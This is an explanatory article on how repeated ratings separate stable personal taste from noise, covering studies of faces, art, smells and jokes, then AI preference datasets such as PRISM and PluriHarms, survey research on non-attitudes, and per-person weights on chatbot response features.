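Leniency is a rater's tendency to rate everything high or low. Shared quality is how far an item's average rating is above or below the overall mean. Personal taste is a rater's lasting like or dislike of an item, beyond what leniency and shared quality predict. If these three parts and the occasion noise are independent, the total variance is L + Q + T + E, the sum of the variances from leniency, quality, taste and noise.

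Suppose people rate smells from 0 to 100 and the overall mean is 50. One rater usually scores 10 points higher than others, and people usually score a certain smell 20 points below the mean. Leniency and shared quality then predict a rating of 50 + 10 − 20 = 40, but the rater gives 70. This single rating can't show how much of the 30-point difference is lasting preference and how much is noise. The difference could be a lasting fondness for the smell, a momentary whim, or a fondness worth 50 points combined with noise of −20.

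Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't separate taste from noise. More raters improve the estimate of the smell's shared quality, and more smells improve the estimate of the rater's leniency, but every new rating also includes an unknown amount of taste and noise. The variance of the remainders, known as the residual, is T + E, and these data can't be used to divide it into T and E.

A second rating of the same smell does. The taste c is the same both times and the noise is different, so the two remainders are c + e₁ and c + e₂. Their product is

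c² + c·e₁ + c·e₂ + e₁·e₂.

If the noise on each occasion is independent of the taste and of the noise on the other occasion, the last three terms average out to zero over many raters and items, which leaves T. Dividing by the variance of the remainders gives their correlation:

T / (T + E).

This corresponds to the stable share for binary choices. Multiplying it by the residual's share of the total variance gives the share of the total variance due to lasting personal taste.

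The calculation has to use the remainders because a person's first and second raw ratings can correlate strongly even when nobody has any personal taste. This would happen if everyone agreed perfectly on which faces were attractive.

### Private and shared taste

Studies of faces typically report high agreement between raters, measured with Cronbach's alpha. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) explain in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* that alpha measures the reliability of the average rating, so it rises with the number of raters. It also does not measure how consistently each person rates the same face more than once.

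Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more: is beauty in the eye of the beholder?*, had people rate the attractiveness of faces twice and estimated how much of the variance came from shared taste and how much from private taste. The two contributed about equally. Kramer and colleagues note that this could be true even when alpha was 0.95. They later found a similar balance for judgments of how trustworthy or dominant a face looks.

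Hönekopp's "beholder index", T / (T + Q), measures how much of the repeatable variation is personal and leaves out noise. The stable share, T / (T + E), measures how much of the disagreement is repeatable. A second version of the beholder index also counts leniency as personal taste, since someone who gives high scores may really like everything more.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied Hönekopp's method to 95 women, mostly psychology students in Vienna. The women looked through 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces to get a sense of the range, then rated each from 1 to 7. A week later they did it all again. About half of them rated according to their own taste, with these results:

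| Source of variation | Abstract artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared quality (Q) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Personal taste (T) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Leniency (L) | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Differences between sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Remaining noise (E) | 22.6% | 18.2% |

The beholder index was 0.74 for artworks and 0.36 for faces, or 0.79 and 0.44 with leniency included. Personal taste made up 67% of the residual variance for artworks (46.5 of 69.1 points) and 59% for faces (25.7 of 43.9 points), so the stable shares were much closer together. People disagreed far more about artworks than about faces, but in both cases most of the disagreement lasted at least a week.

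The sessions row includes days when someone scored everything higher or lower than usual, perhaps because of a passing mood. These shifts accounted for only 1.2% of the variance for artworks and 1.1% for faces. If a mood changed someone's opinion of only some items, that change would count as remaining noise. The estimates come from only about 50 people, and Leder and colleagues give no margins of error because they consider the standard ones misleading for variance components. If people remembered their ratings from the week before, that would also have made taste look more stable than it was.

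The other women had to ignore their own taste and rate each item as people in general would. Their ratings still differed in stable ways, with a taste component of 38.2% for artworks and 19.2% for faces. In this group, that component may reflect different beliefs about what other people like. Developers who ask raters to judge on behalf of a typical user could get the same result, and would be wrong to assume that every stable difference reflects what the rater wants.

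The beholder index also depends on how varied the items are. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* notes that Hönekopp's estimates of shared taste changed considerably with the variety of the faces.

In the Vienna data, the variance in face ratings was 1.18 for shared quality and 0.68 for taste. If the researchers had picked more similar faces and halved the shared variance to 0.59, the beholder index would have risen from 0.36 to 0.53 without anyone's taste changing. The stable share would have stayed the same, because its calculation excludes shared quality.

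*Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* found that people's judgments have more in common when they rate something directly visible, such as masculinity, and are more personal when they rate something like trustworthiness. Yes-or-no answers also produced more shared variance than ratings on a scale.

### Smells and jokes

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed a dozen datasets of ratings and similarity judgments. In one of them, collected by Keller and Vosshall, 55 people rated the pleasantness of 480 odour molecules at two concentrations each. The raters' leniency and the odours' shared quality explained 32% of the variance, leaving a residual of 68%.

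The participants smelled 20 of the molecules more than once, and the remainders from the repeated ratings had a correlation of 0.31. Higashi doesn't calculate the split, but it follows directly:

- lasting personal taste is 0.31 × 68%, or about 21% of the total variance;
- occasion noise is the other 47%.

Treating the whole residual as personal taste would overestimate taste more than threefold. The split between taste and noise assumes that the 20 repeated molecules were typical of all 480. Taste would account for 14% of the variance if the correlation for the full set were 0.2, and 27% if it were 0.4.

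Higashi analysed 11,067 people's ratings of how funny 150 jokes were. Differences between jokes explained 8% of the variance, and the residual was 60%. Higashi reports no retest for the jokes, so the residual cannot be split into lasting taste and noise. Lasting taste would account for about 19% of the variance if the residual were as stable as the one for odours, and about 40% if it were as stable as the one for the Vienna artworks.

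When people haven't rated the same items twice, prediction can still provide some evidence of personal taste. Noise in one rating can't be predicted from a person's other ratings, so if those ratings improve on a prediction from the item's average, some of the disagreement must be taste. Higashi tested a standard recommendation method that compares a new person's ratings with those of many others. Given the new person's ratings of 100 jokes, it raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings by 0.13 over a prediction from each joke's average. So some of the disagreement about jokes is personal taste, but this result doesn't show how much.

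A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The same method improved odour predictions by only 0.01, even with 200 ratings per person, although the repeated ratings suggest that 21% of the variance is lasting taste. There may have been too few raters for the method to find enough people who respond to smells in similar ways. People's tastes in smells may also be specific to single molecules, in which case their ratings of other molecules would be of little use for prediction.

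When the retest correlation is low, a single rating reveals very little about a person's taste, but thousands of ratings together can still describe it well. In the SCUT-FBP5500 dataset, 60 people rated the attractiveness of 5,500 faces from 1 to 5, and seven of them rated every face twice. Between the two rounds, the remainders had a correlation of only 0.12, which Higashi attributes to the noise in whole-number ratings on such a short scale. But when Higashi used all the faces to measure how similar the raters' tastes were to one another, the measurements had a reliability of 0.975.

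### Different emphasis or opposite tastes

Two people can have lasting disagreements about paintings for several reasons. Both may prefer figurative art, one much more strongly than the other. One may prefer figurative art and the other abstract art. Or one may love a particular painting because it reminds them of home. Variance components can't distinguish these cases, and Higashi built a set of models to do so.

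The models describe each item with eight numbers, which for artworks come from an image-recognition system, and predict a rating from a weighted sum of them. Higashi compared four versions:

- **No personal differences:** everyone has the same weights.
- **Emphasis:** a person's weights can be larger or smaller than the shared ones but can't change sign. If the shared weight on figurativeness is +2, one person's could be +0.5 and another's +4.
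- **Reversal:** weights can take any value, so someone's weight on figurativeness could be −1.
- **Item-specific taste:** each person also gets a separate adjustment for each item.

Higashi trained the models on some raters and tested them on others. For each new person, a model estimated the weights from some of their ratings and predicted the rest. If allowing reversal improves these predictions, some people probably differ in more than emphasis.

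The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

| Items | Ratings used per new person | Prediction from average ratings | Emphasis model | Further gain from allowing reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (London Set) | 20 | 0.590 | 0.622 | 0.001 |
| Artworks | 100 | 0.435 | 0.554 | 0.021 |
| Jokes | 50 | 0.341 | 0.400 | 0.004 |
| Odours | 100 | 0.513 | 0.512 | Not given |

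For faces, emphasis was nearly always enough. Item-specific adjustments didn't help with faces the model hadn't seen in training, and in the London Set they reduced the correlation from 0.441 to 0.203. Higashi tested these adjustments only on faces, so the results don't rule out item-specific tastes for paintings or smells. A reaction to one item that is unrelated to a person's other reactions would look like noise in any test of this kind, and detecting it would require having the person rate the same item again.

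The gain from allowing reversal was clearest for artworks, but even a gain near zero wouldn't prove that nobody has opposite tastes. The emphasis model can fit opposite tastes by learning the same feature twice with opposite signs and weighting the two copies differently for each person. Higashi therefore also estimated each person's weights directly from their own ratings. These weights pointed away from the population's overall direction for 1.6% of raters in the London Set, none of the 60 in SCUT-FBP5500, and 9.6% of the 553 who rated artworks.

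The art raters differed most in how much they preferred figurative to abstract works. About 28% leaned the opposite way from the population as a whole (24% to 30%, depending on which image-recognition system supplied the features). This preference was highly consistent, as estimates from two separate halves of the artworks correlated at 0.96.

People's weights formed a distribution with a single peak, and the population's weight was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero. A bell curve centred there would put 27% of people on the other side of zero, so the 28% were not a separate group. A developer dividing such raters into two types would have to draw the line among many people with weak preferences.

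Knowing raters' age, gender or stated interest in art didn't help much in predicting their taste. The model could predict most of the variation in how much people liked abstract art from 100 ratings, but the same estimates contained almost no information about those characteristics.

Reversal was much rarer when other people judged some of the same paintings. Higashi analysed 129 people's ratings of 2,345 of the paintings. These raters were mainly university students in Japan and China, whereas the original raters were mostly European members of the public.

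| Measure | Original raters | Mainly students in Japan and China |
|---|---|---|
| Overall weights opposed to the population's | 9.6% | 3.1% |
| Prefer abstract art | 17.0% | 7.0% |
| Improvement in correlation from personal emphasis | 0.123 | 0.028 |

Higashi doesn't give a figure equivalent to the 28% for the second group. The difference could come from culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale, which ran from 0 to 100 for the original raters and from 0 to 6 for the others. The second group's smaller size doesn't explain it, because the improvement was still at least 0.093 when Higashi cut the original sample to match.

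Having tastes opposite to the majority's also wasn't a general personality trait. The second group rated fashion and landscape images too, and people with opposite tastes in art were no more likely than others to have opposite tastes in fashion or landscapes.

### What carries over to AI responses

The additive model also applies to preference comparisons. If someone scores responses A and B, the difference between the scores is

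(quality of A − quality of B) + (taste for A − taste for B) + (noise for A − noise for B).

A rater's leniency cancels out because it adds the same amount to both scores. Taste and noise remain mixed, so researchers still need repeated ratings to separate them.

One of Higashi's tests, which closely resembles a preference comparison, was to predict which of two items with nearly equal average ratings a particular person had rated higher. The emphasis model was right for 62% of artwork pairs, 57% of face pairs and 54% of joke pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

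A model can be right 62% of the time on evenly split pairs only if people's chances of choosing a given option differ from 50% by at least 12 percentage points on average. By the formula for binary choices, the stable share for artworks is therefore at least 0.12² / 0.25, or about 6%. The true share could be much higher, because the model captures only tastes that can be predicted from a person's other ratings.

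AI preference data are harder to divide into components because few people judge each item. About 24 people rated each artwork in Higashi's main art dataset, whereas public AI datasets often have three to five raters per pair. With four raters, each person's rating makes up a quarter of the item's average, so subtracting the average also removes some of the personal taste and noise that researchers want to measure. If people write their own prompts, they may have no items in common.

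The warning about similar items applies strongly to AI responses, because developers often compare two responses from the same model, and these may differ little in overall quality. A high beholder index for such pairs wouldn't mean that people want very different chatbots.

Reversal matters for personalization. A developer can adjust how strongly a chatbot pursues qualities that everyone likes if raters differ only in emphasis, but more emphasis on length won't suit both raters who want longer answers and raters who want shorter ones. The results for faces and paintings can't show which situation is more common for chatbots, but researchers can estimate personal weights on features of AI responses in much the same way.

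These percentages don't carry over to ratings of chatbot answers. The size of personal differences changed several-fold when a different group rated the same paintings. The Vienna participants saw each picture for five seconds, while a chatbot's answer can take minutes to read, so raters have more chances to skip passages or lose attention. Studies of art also don't have to separate lasting tastes from lasting mistakes about facts, because a painting can't be factually wrong.

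## Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Leder and colleagues could separate taste from noise in ratings of art and faces because they had planned repeat ratings. Planned retests are rare in AI data, but people sometimes rate the same response twice by accident, or rate two prompts that mean nearly the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for such cases in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they argue that developers need to know whether ratings reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

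### The two datasets

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. They asked each person to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to the person, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, and the participant rated two of its responses at each later turn. The dataset contains 68,371 rated responses from 8,011 conversations.

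Kirk and colleagues did not define a good response because they wanted people to apply their own standards. They chose a slider because it records how strongly people like a response, though they acknowledge that it adds some noise to each person's ratings. People who asked the same question, such as whether God exists, still differed in which answers they preferred.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of prompts instead of responses. 100 people in the United States rated how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of 150 prompts helpfully. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a request for help with child trafficking. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. An algorithm then selected the 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of the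 range, with no more than two versions of any one request. Everyone rated every prompt once. The 100 people do not include eight others who failed an attention check.

### Counting inconsistent pairs

To find near-repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues used software that converts each text into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are, with 1 meaning identical. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so they lowered the threshold to 0.7 there. They called a pair inconsistent if the same person's scores for the two texts differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

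They chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's paired scores, and they treat anything larger as more than ordinary noise. But if those differences followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them would exceed one standard deviation, so this cutoff will label many pairs inconsistent in almost any dataset. Independent noise with a standard deviation of only 10.6 points in each rating is enough to give the difference between two ratings a standard deviation of 15 (10.6 × √2).

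Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. The rest weren't repeats. In those pairs, the rater gave different scores to different responses, as someone with preferences would be expected to do.

The appendix also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 19.9% across all pairs. The two figures appear to come from different sets of pairs, though a median can also differ from a pooled rate if a few consistent people contribute most of the pairs. One of the paper's robustness checks uses 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, and 54.9% of those are inconsistent, which is close to the median.

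PRISM's design suggests that the extra pairs came from matching up responses to the same opening message. Its published totals imply an average of about 3.75 responses to each opening message. Pairing the responses within each opening turn would produce between 42,000 and 44,000 pairs, close to the size of the larger set. If the set contains mostly such pairs, a typical "inconsistency" in it is someone preferring one model's answer to another's.

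### Forty-four repeated ratings

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the same person had rated the same response by the same model to the same prompt. In the 44 cases left, the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. They sorted the cases into four categories.

| Category | What the rating reflects | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
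| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot, from whatever comes to mind | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or carelessness | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A real view that is still forming | 1 (2%) | An AI's agreement that insurrection leaders are not good people scored 63 and 85 |

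The percentages describe only inconsistent ratings, because Ghafouri and colleagues had already removed every pair with close scores. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are overall. If, for example, a fifth of all exact repeats were inconsistent, there would be 220 exact repeats, and the 25 non-attitudes would make up 11% of them. One person can also supply several cases, since the three scores for the greeting make three pairs.

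The categories depend heavily on what the conversation was about. Ghafouri and colleagues classified a case as a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a plausible preference anyone might have about the response. This category included all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and other small talk, seven of the eight involving factual questions, and no others. They take this pattern as evidence that the categories capture something real, but they had used the type of content to decide on the category, so they were bound to find some relationship.

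The 44 cases offer little support for the paper's claim that non-attitudes are common in judgments about values. Only four involved value-laden content, and none of those was a non-attitude.

It is also unclear whether much time passed between the two ratings. One of the repeated prompts is "I disagree. Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person," which few people would type twice word for word. After the opening turn, however, PRISM participants rated two responses from the same model, and short responses sometimes come out identical. Some of the 44 cases are therefore probably identical responses shown side by side and scored differently. Those scores would suggest inattention or a belief that the task required different scores, and they would not show how preferences change over time.

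When the repeats came from separate turns, the response may have appeared beside different alternatives. A rater who uses the slider to compare the responses on the screen could score a plain greeting very high next to a garbled one and much lower next to a friendlier one, while always ranking the three greetings in the same order.

Some scores may not be deliberate judgments. Participants couldn't see the slider's numerical value, yet four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some participants may have left it there.

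### Similar prompts about harm

The PluriHarms analysis covers seven pairs of similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of these pairs. For example, both prompts in one pair were requests for a story about children tormenting a cat, but only one included a request to describe the cat's injuries. On these four pairs, people rated the supposedly milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 31 of 392 cases (7.9%). They rated the more harmful prompt higher by at least that much in about 106 cases. The paper's headline count of 240 inconsistent pairs of ratings includes those 106.

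The other three pairs were meant to be equivalent requests in different words.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm ratings | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute large gaps like this to constructed preferences, and compare them to a classic framing effect in which people choose differently when told "90% survival" instead of "10% mortality". But PluriHarms never repeats a prompt word for word, so we don't know how often the same people would give identical text ratings 30 points apart, and can't tell how much of the inconsistency comes from the wording.

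The wording clearly affected ratings of the reactor pair, because the averages differ by 15 points. But many raters shared this reaction, and it may have been sensible. The prompt with the higher average asks for steps that ignore alarms, which people could reasonably find worse than a plan for suppressing automatic shutdown.

### Why consistent raters seemed harsher

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent people rated prompts as less harmful. If that result holds, inconsistency doesn't cancel out when ratings are averaged, and careless or undecided raters would make an AI trained on their ratings more permissive.

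However, their measure of consistency isn't based on repeated questions. They grouped the prompts into themes such as child harm or privacy and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variance they would expect from a random selection of the same person's ratings:

inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / expected variance of a random group.

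A low ratio means that someone gave similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. But Li and colleagues chose the prompts to vary in harm, so a careful rater should give them different scores. Someone who gave every prompt about child harm a 95 would look very consistent by this measure.

The top of the scale can make harsh raters look more consistent. Suppose a lenient rater scores four prompts on one theme 40, 60, 80 and 100. A harsh rater sees the same differences between the prompts but rates each one 30 points higher. Because the scale stops at 100, the harsh rater's scores are 70, 90, 100 and 100. The variance is 500 for the lenient rater and 150 for the harsh one. If a random group of either person's ratings has a variance of 1,000, their inconsistency ratios are 0.5 and 0.15, even though they see the same differences between the prompts.

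The correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Dividing by a person's own variance corrects for some of the ceiling's effect, but not for themes that are more harmful than average. The ceiling may not explain the whole correlation, because the bottom of the scale would compress very lenient people's ratings in the same way. Researchers would have to ask the same people about the same prompts again to find out how much of the correlation reflects real inconsistency.

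In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the ratio's variance, while differences between people account for 11%.

The paper's abstract reports that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts the average rating by more than 13 points, but the actual shift is about 6.6 points. The larger figure is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of raters. Removing the less consistent half moves the overall average by only half that gap.

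The abstract also reports that filtering changes the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from a simulation in which Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and recorded whether most of them scored a prompt above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3% of them, and the share comes close to 18.6% only when the other 11 are added. Splitting the raters in half at random would also change some verdicts, so Ghafouri and colleagues needed to compare their results with a random split to show that consistency was responsible.

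### Absent opinions or vague questions

The term "non-attitude" comes from research on political surveys. Interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and the answers from different years were only weakly correlated. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, concluded that much of the public had no meaningful beliefs, even about issues that politicians had fought over for years. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues note that answers can shift dramatically when a survey adds a "don't know" option.

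Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people construct preferences when asked, citing experiments in which people chose one option and then rated the rejected one higher. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students may have done something similar, as their choices matched their own ratings only 60% of the time.

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) showed that vague questions could produce the same weak correlations. Suppose a survey asks whether the government should do more about housing. Someone with a settled view could agree one year and disagree the next if they imagined a cheap programme the first time and an expensive one the second. Achen estimated how vague the questions and answer categories were, and attributed nearly all the inconsistency in the main earlier study to the questions.

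### Correcting for unreliability

Random error in two measurements weakens the correlation between them. If researchers know the reliability of each measurement, they can estimate what the correlation would be without the error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2).

If people's answers to a question in two different years have a correlation of 0.4, and the question has a reliability of 0.5 both times, the corrected correlation is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so people's underlying opinions were fairly stable. If the reliability is 0.4 both times, the corrected correlation is 1, so nobody's underlying opinion changed relative to other people's.

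A public with few opinions can produce the same numbers, so they don't prove Achen right. Suppose 40% of people have fixed opinions and always report them accurately, while the other 60% pick an answer at random each time, with the same overall mix of answers as the first group. The correlation between the two years is again 0.4. A researcher who asks the question twice in quick succession to measure its reliability will also get 0.4. The correction will then make opinions look perfectly stable, even though most people have none, because the formula removes random error whether it comes from the question or from the person.

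### Separating noise from real change

Answers can also differ because people change their minds. With only two interviews, researchers can't tell whether a weak correlation between them comes from unreliable answers or changed opinions. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise published a method for separating the two using three interviews.

It relies on the fact that unreliability weakens every correlation by the same proportion, while real change accumulates. Let r₁₂ be the correlation between the first and second interviews, r₂₃ between the second and third, and r₁₃ between the first and third. If the question is equally reliable each time, then

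reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃.

The stability of the underlying opinions from the first interview to the second is r₁₃ / r₂₃. The table shows the method's results for three cases where answers from neighbouring interviews have a correlation of 0.5.

| Correlation between first and third interviews | Reliability | Stability of opinions between neighbouring interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
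| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the top row, the longer gap makes no difference, so all the inconsistency is random. In the bottom row, answers are perfectly reliable and people changed. The method therefore also works when researchers expect change. Valera applied it in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* to 74 adults who took a test on family planning once before a training course and twice afterwards.

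*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* identifies two weaknesses. The estimates can vary a lot from sample to sample, especially if opinions change quickly. The method also assumes that each new opinion depends only on the one before it, and the estimates can be badly wrong if that is false. Suppose opinions have a lasting part and a part that changes with the news, so that true opinions have a correlation of 0.8 between any two interviews, however far apart. If the question has a reliability of 0.75, all three observed correlations will be 0.6. Heise's method would then give a reliability of 0.6 and perfectly stable opinions, because it counts sincere but temporary views as error.

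According to Zaller and Feldman (1992), studies with three to five interviews suggest that almost all instability in political answers is random, which largely rules out real changes of mind as the cause. This doesn't settle the dispute between Converse, who attributed the instability to absent opinions, and Achen, who attributed it to vague questions, since either would make answers vary at random.

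### Averaging several questions

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, tried to reduce the error instead of correcting for it afterwards. They averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad issue, such as the government's role in the economy. The averages were much more stable than answers to single questions. Stability kept rising as they added questions, and eventually approached that of people's identification with a political party. The averages also explained how people voted much better than single answers did.

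If one question has a reliability of 0.4, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an average of ten similar questions a reliability of 10 × 0.4 / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or 0.87.

This is good evidence that people have stable general leanings, since answering every question at random wouldn't produce it. But someone can lean towards a larger role for government and still have no opinion about a particular housing bill. People also answer the single question on party identification about as consistently as they score on scales made up of 25 policy questions. This is hard to explain if single questions are simply too noisy, and it suggests that some opinions are firmer than others.

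### Missing preferences in AI ratings

The position paper cites Converse but not Achen, although Achen's argument applies well to PRISM. A person who is happy with any polite greeting has a stable opinion of "Hi there! How can I help you today?" But they have to place that opinion on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidance on what the points mean. They could give the greeting 100 because nothing is wrong with it, or 50 because it is unremarkable. The score of 10 is harder to explain this way.

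Ghafouri and colleagues have a category for failures of measurement, but they used it only when someone gave a decent score to an obviously broken response. On Achen's view, many of their 25 non-attitudes might also belong in that category. The distinction matters in practice because Ghafouri and colleagues recommend discarding or downweighting non-attitudes but fixing the question when the measurement is at fault.

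A single inconsistent pair can't show which explanation is right. Researchers could find out by changing how they ask.

| What researchers could do | If the preference is missing | If it is badly measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a clearer question or label the points on the scale | Answers stay unstable | Answers become more stable |
| Average ratings of several similar responses | The average is no more repeatable than a single rating | The average is more repeatable |
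| Offer a "no preference" option | People often choose it | Most people still give a rating |
| Compare the ratings with the person's later choices | The ratings don't predict the choices | Better ratings predict the choices better |

The answer could also differ between kinds of content. A rater may have no preference between two greetings but a strong one about whether chatbots should take political positions, so researchers would need to run these tests separately for each kind.

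Li and colleagues already ran a version of the last test. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, 100 of a person's harm ratings and asked it to predict the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. As with Higashi's joke ratings, this improvement suggests that people differ consistently. Part of it may come from the model learning that someone gives high or low scores in general. Because each person rated everything in one session, the result can't show whether the differences last.

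Another finding by Ghafouri and colleagues could support Achen. They tried to predict which people would be inconsistent from their age, education, politics, values and other traits, and found almost no relationship. They conclude that developers can't solve the inconsistency problem by screening out certain kinds of people. In the survey dispute, some researchers found that well-informed people's answers were hardly more stable than other people's, and concluded that the questions were mainly to blame. By the same reasoning, the rating task would be mainly to blame here, although the inconsistency ratio is too indirect a measure to be strong evidence.

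Ansolabehere's *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error* includes inattentive respondents among the causes of measurement error, along with vague concepts and confusing wording. A clearer scale won't correct errors caused by inattention.

### Replies to objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as a simpler explanation for their results, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut prompts consistently, and because they vary with the prompts' content and wording. Everyone in PluriHarms passed the attention checks, since Li and colleagues had already excluded anyone who failed one. But three checks among more than 150 prompts can't show that a person read every prompt, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't analyze more and less attentive raters separately. The link with content doesn't rule out inattention either,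 since people may pay less attention to a greeting than to an argument about slavery.

A second objection is that developers could handle inconsistency with a better statistical model of noise, such as one that gives each rater a separate error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies. A response from someone with no preference contains no preference to recover, whereas a constructed preference is informative if the developer knows how the question was framed. They add that inconsistency leans towards permissive judgments, which an ordinary noise model wouldn't predict. The first argument holds without their data, but the second depends on the inconsistency ratio, which has problems at the top of the scale.

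They argue that some errors don't average out even in a large dataset, because those errors depend on wording or other conditions that many raters share. The reactor prompts are a plausible example. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in the data that companies use, or whether filtering out inconsistent ratings produces a better reward model. They also accept that human ratings may become less important as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers, but they expect these ratings to remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

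Another objection is cost, but they recommend repeating only 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person to measure that person's consistency. For choices between two responses, even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate, because someone who repeats their choice 75% of the time could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95%. But a 10,000-rating project with five raters would collect 500 repeats in total, enough to measure the overall retest rate to within about four percentage points.

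## Personal weights on features of AI responses

Researchers can use PRISM to look for tastes that show up across many different responses, such as a liking for long answers, but it contains too few exact repeats to measure how often people contradict themselves about a single response. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used 29,347 ratings by 1,396 participants to estimate how strongly 12 features, including length, lists and refusals, were associated with ratings, and how much these associations varied from person to person. They found lasting differences between people, but six conversations per person were too few to identify each person's tastes.

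### Comparing responses to the same prompt

Chen and colleagues compared only responses to the same opening message. Subtracting each conversation's average rating removes the effect of a rater's leniency, as a preference comparison does. If a generous rater gives two responses 90 and 80 and a harsh rater gives them 45 and 35, both are left with +5 and −5. Subtracting the average also removes anything else that raises or lowers all the ratings in a conversation, such as an easy question or a good mood.

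In their main analysis of personal differences, Chen and colleagues divided each person's ratings by the usual spread of that person's ratings within a conversation. Otherwise, a rater who uses the whole slider would still seem to care more about every feature than one who stays near the middle. They also adjusted for which model wrote a response and where it appeared on the screen. Without the adjustment for model, a good model that happened to be wordy would make length look more valuable than it is.

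Of the 12 features, length had the strongest average association with ratings. A response that was longer by one standard deviation of the length differences within conversations scored 5.56 points higher, or 0.23 of the standard deviation of a person's own ratings. Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" went with lower ratings, by 2.14 points per standard deviation.

### Splitting a weight into two parts

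The figure of 0.23 is an average weight, and people may differ from it. Chen and colleagues used a mixed model, which describes these differences with two extra terms:

weight in one conversation = average weight + personal deviation + conversation deviation.

The personal deviation is the same in all of someone's conversations, while the conversation deviation is new each time. For example, a person with a personal deviation of −0.10 has a lasting weight of 0.13 on length. If they want a full answer to a complicated question, a conversation deviation of +0.20 would raise their weight to 0.33 for that conversation.

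The model can separate personal deviation from noise because only personal deviation makes one person's conversations resemble each other. Repeated ratings of faces separate taste from noise in the same way, except that the repeated quantity there is a rating instead of a weight.

Six of the 12 features had a statistically significant personal component, and five remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. The table shows those five, in the same units as the 0.23. The last column is calculated from the squares of the other two.

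| Feature | Standard deviation between people | Standard deviation between one person's conversations | Lasting part of the variation in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 | 0.17 | 50% |
| Refusal or "as an AI" language | 0.12 | 0.13 | 46% |
| Coherence (no cut-off or repeated text) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 28% |
| Density of numbers and names | 0.09 | 0.12 | 32% |
| Lists and headings | 0.08 | Near 0 | Nearly all |

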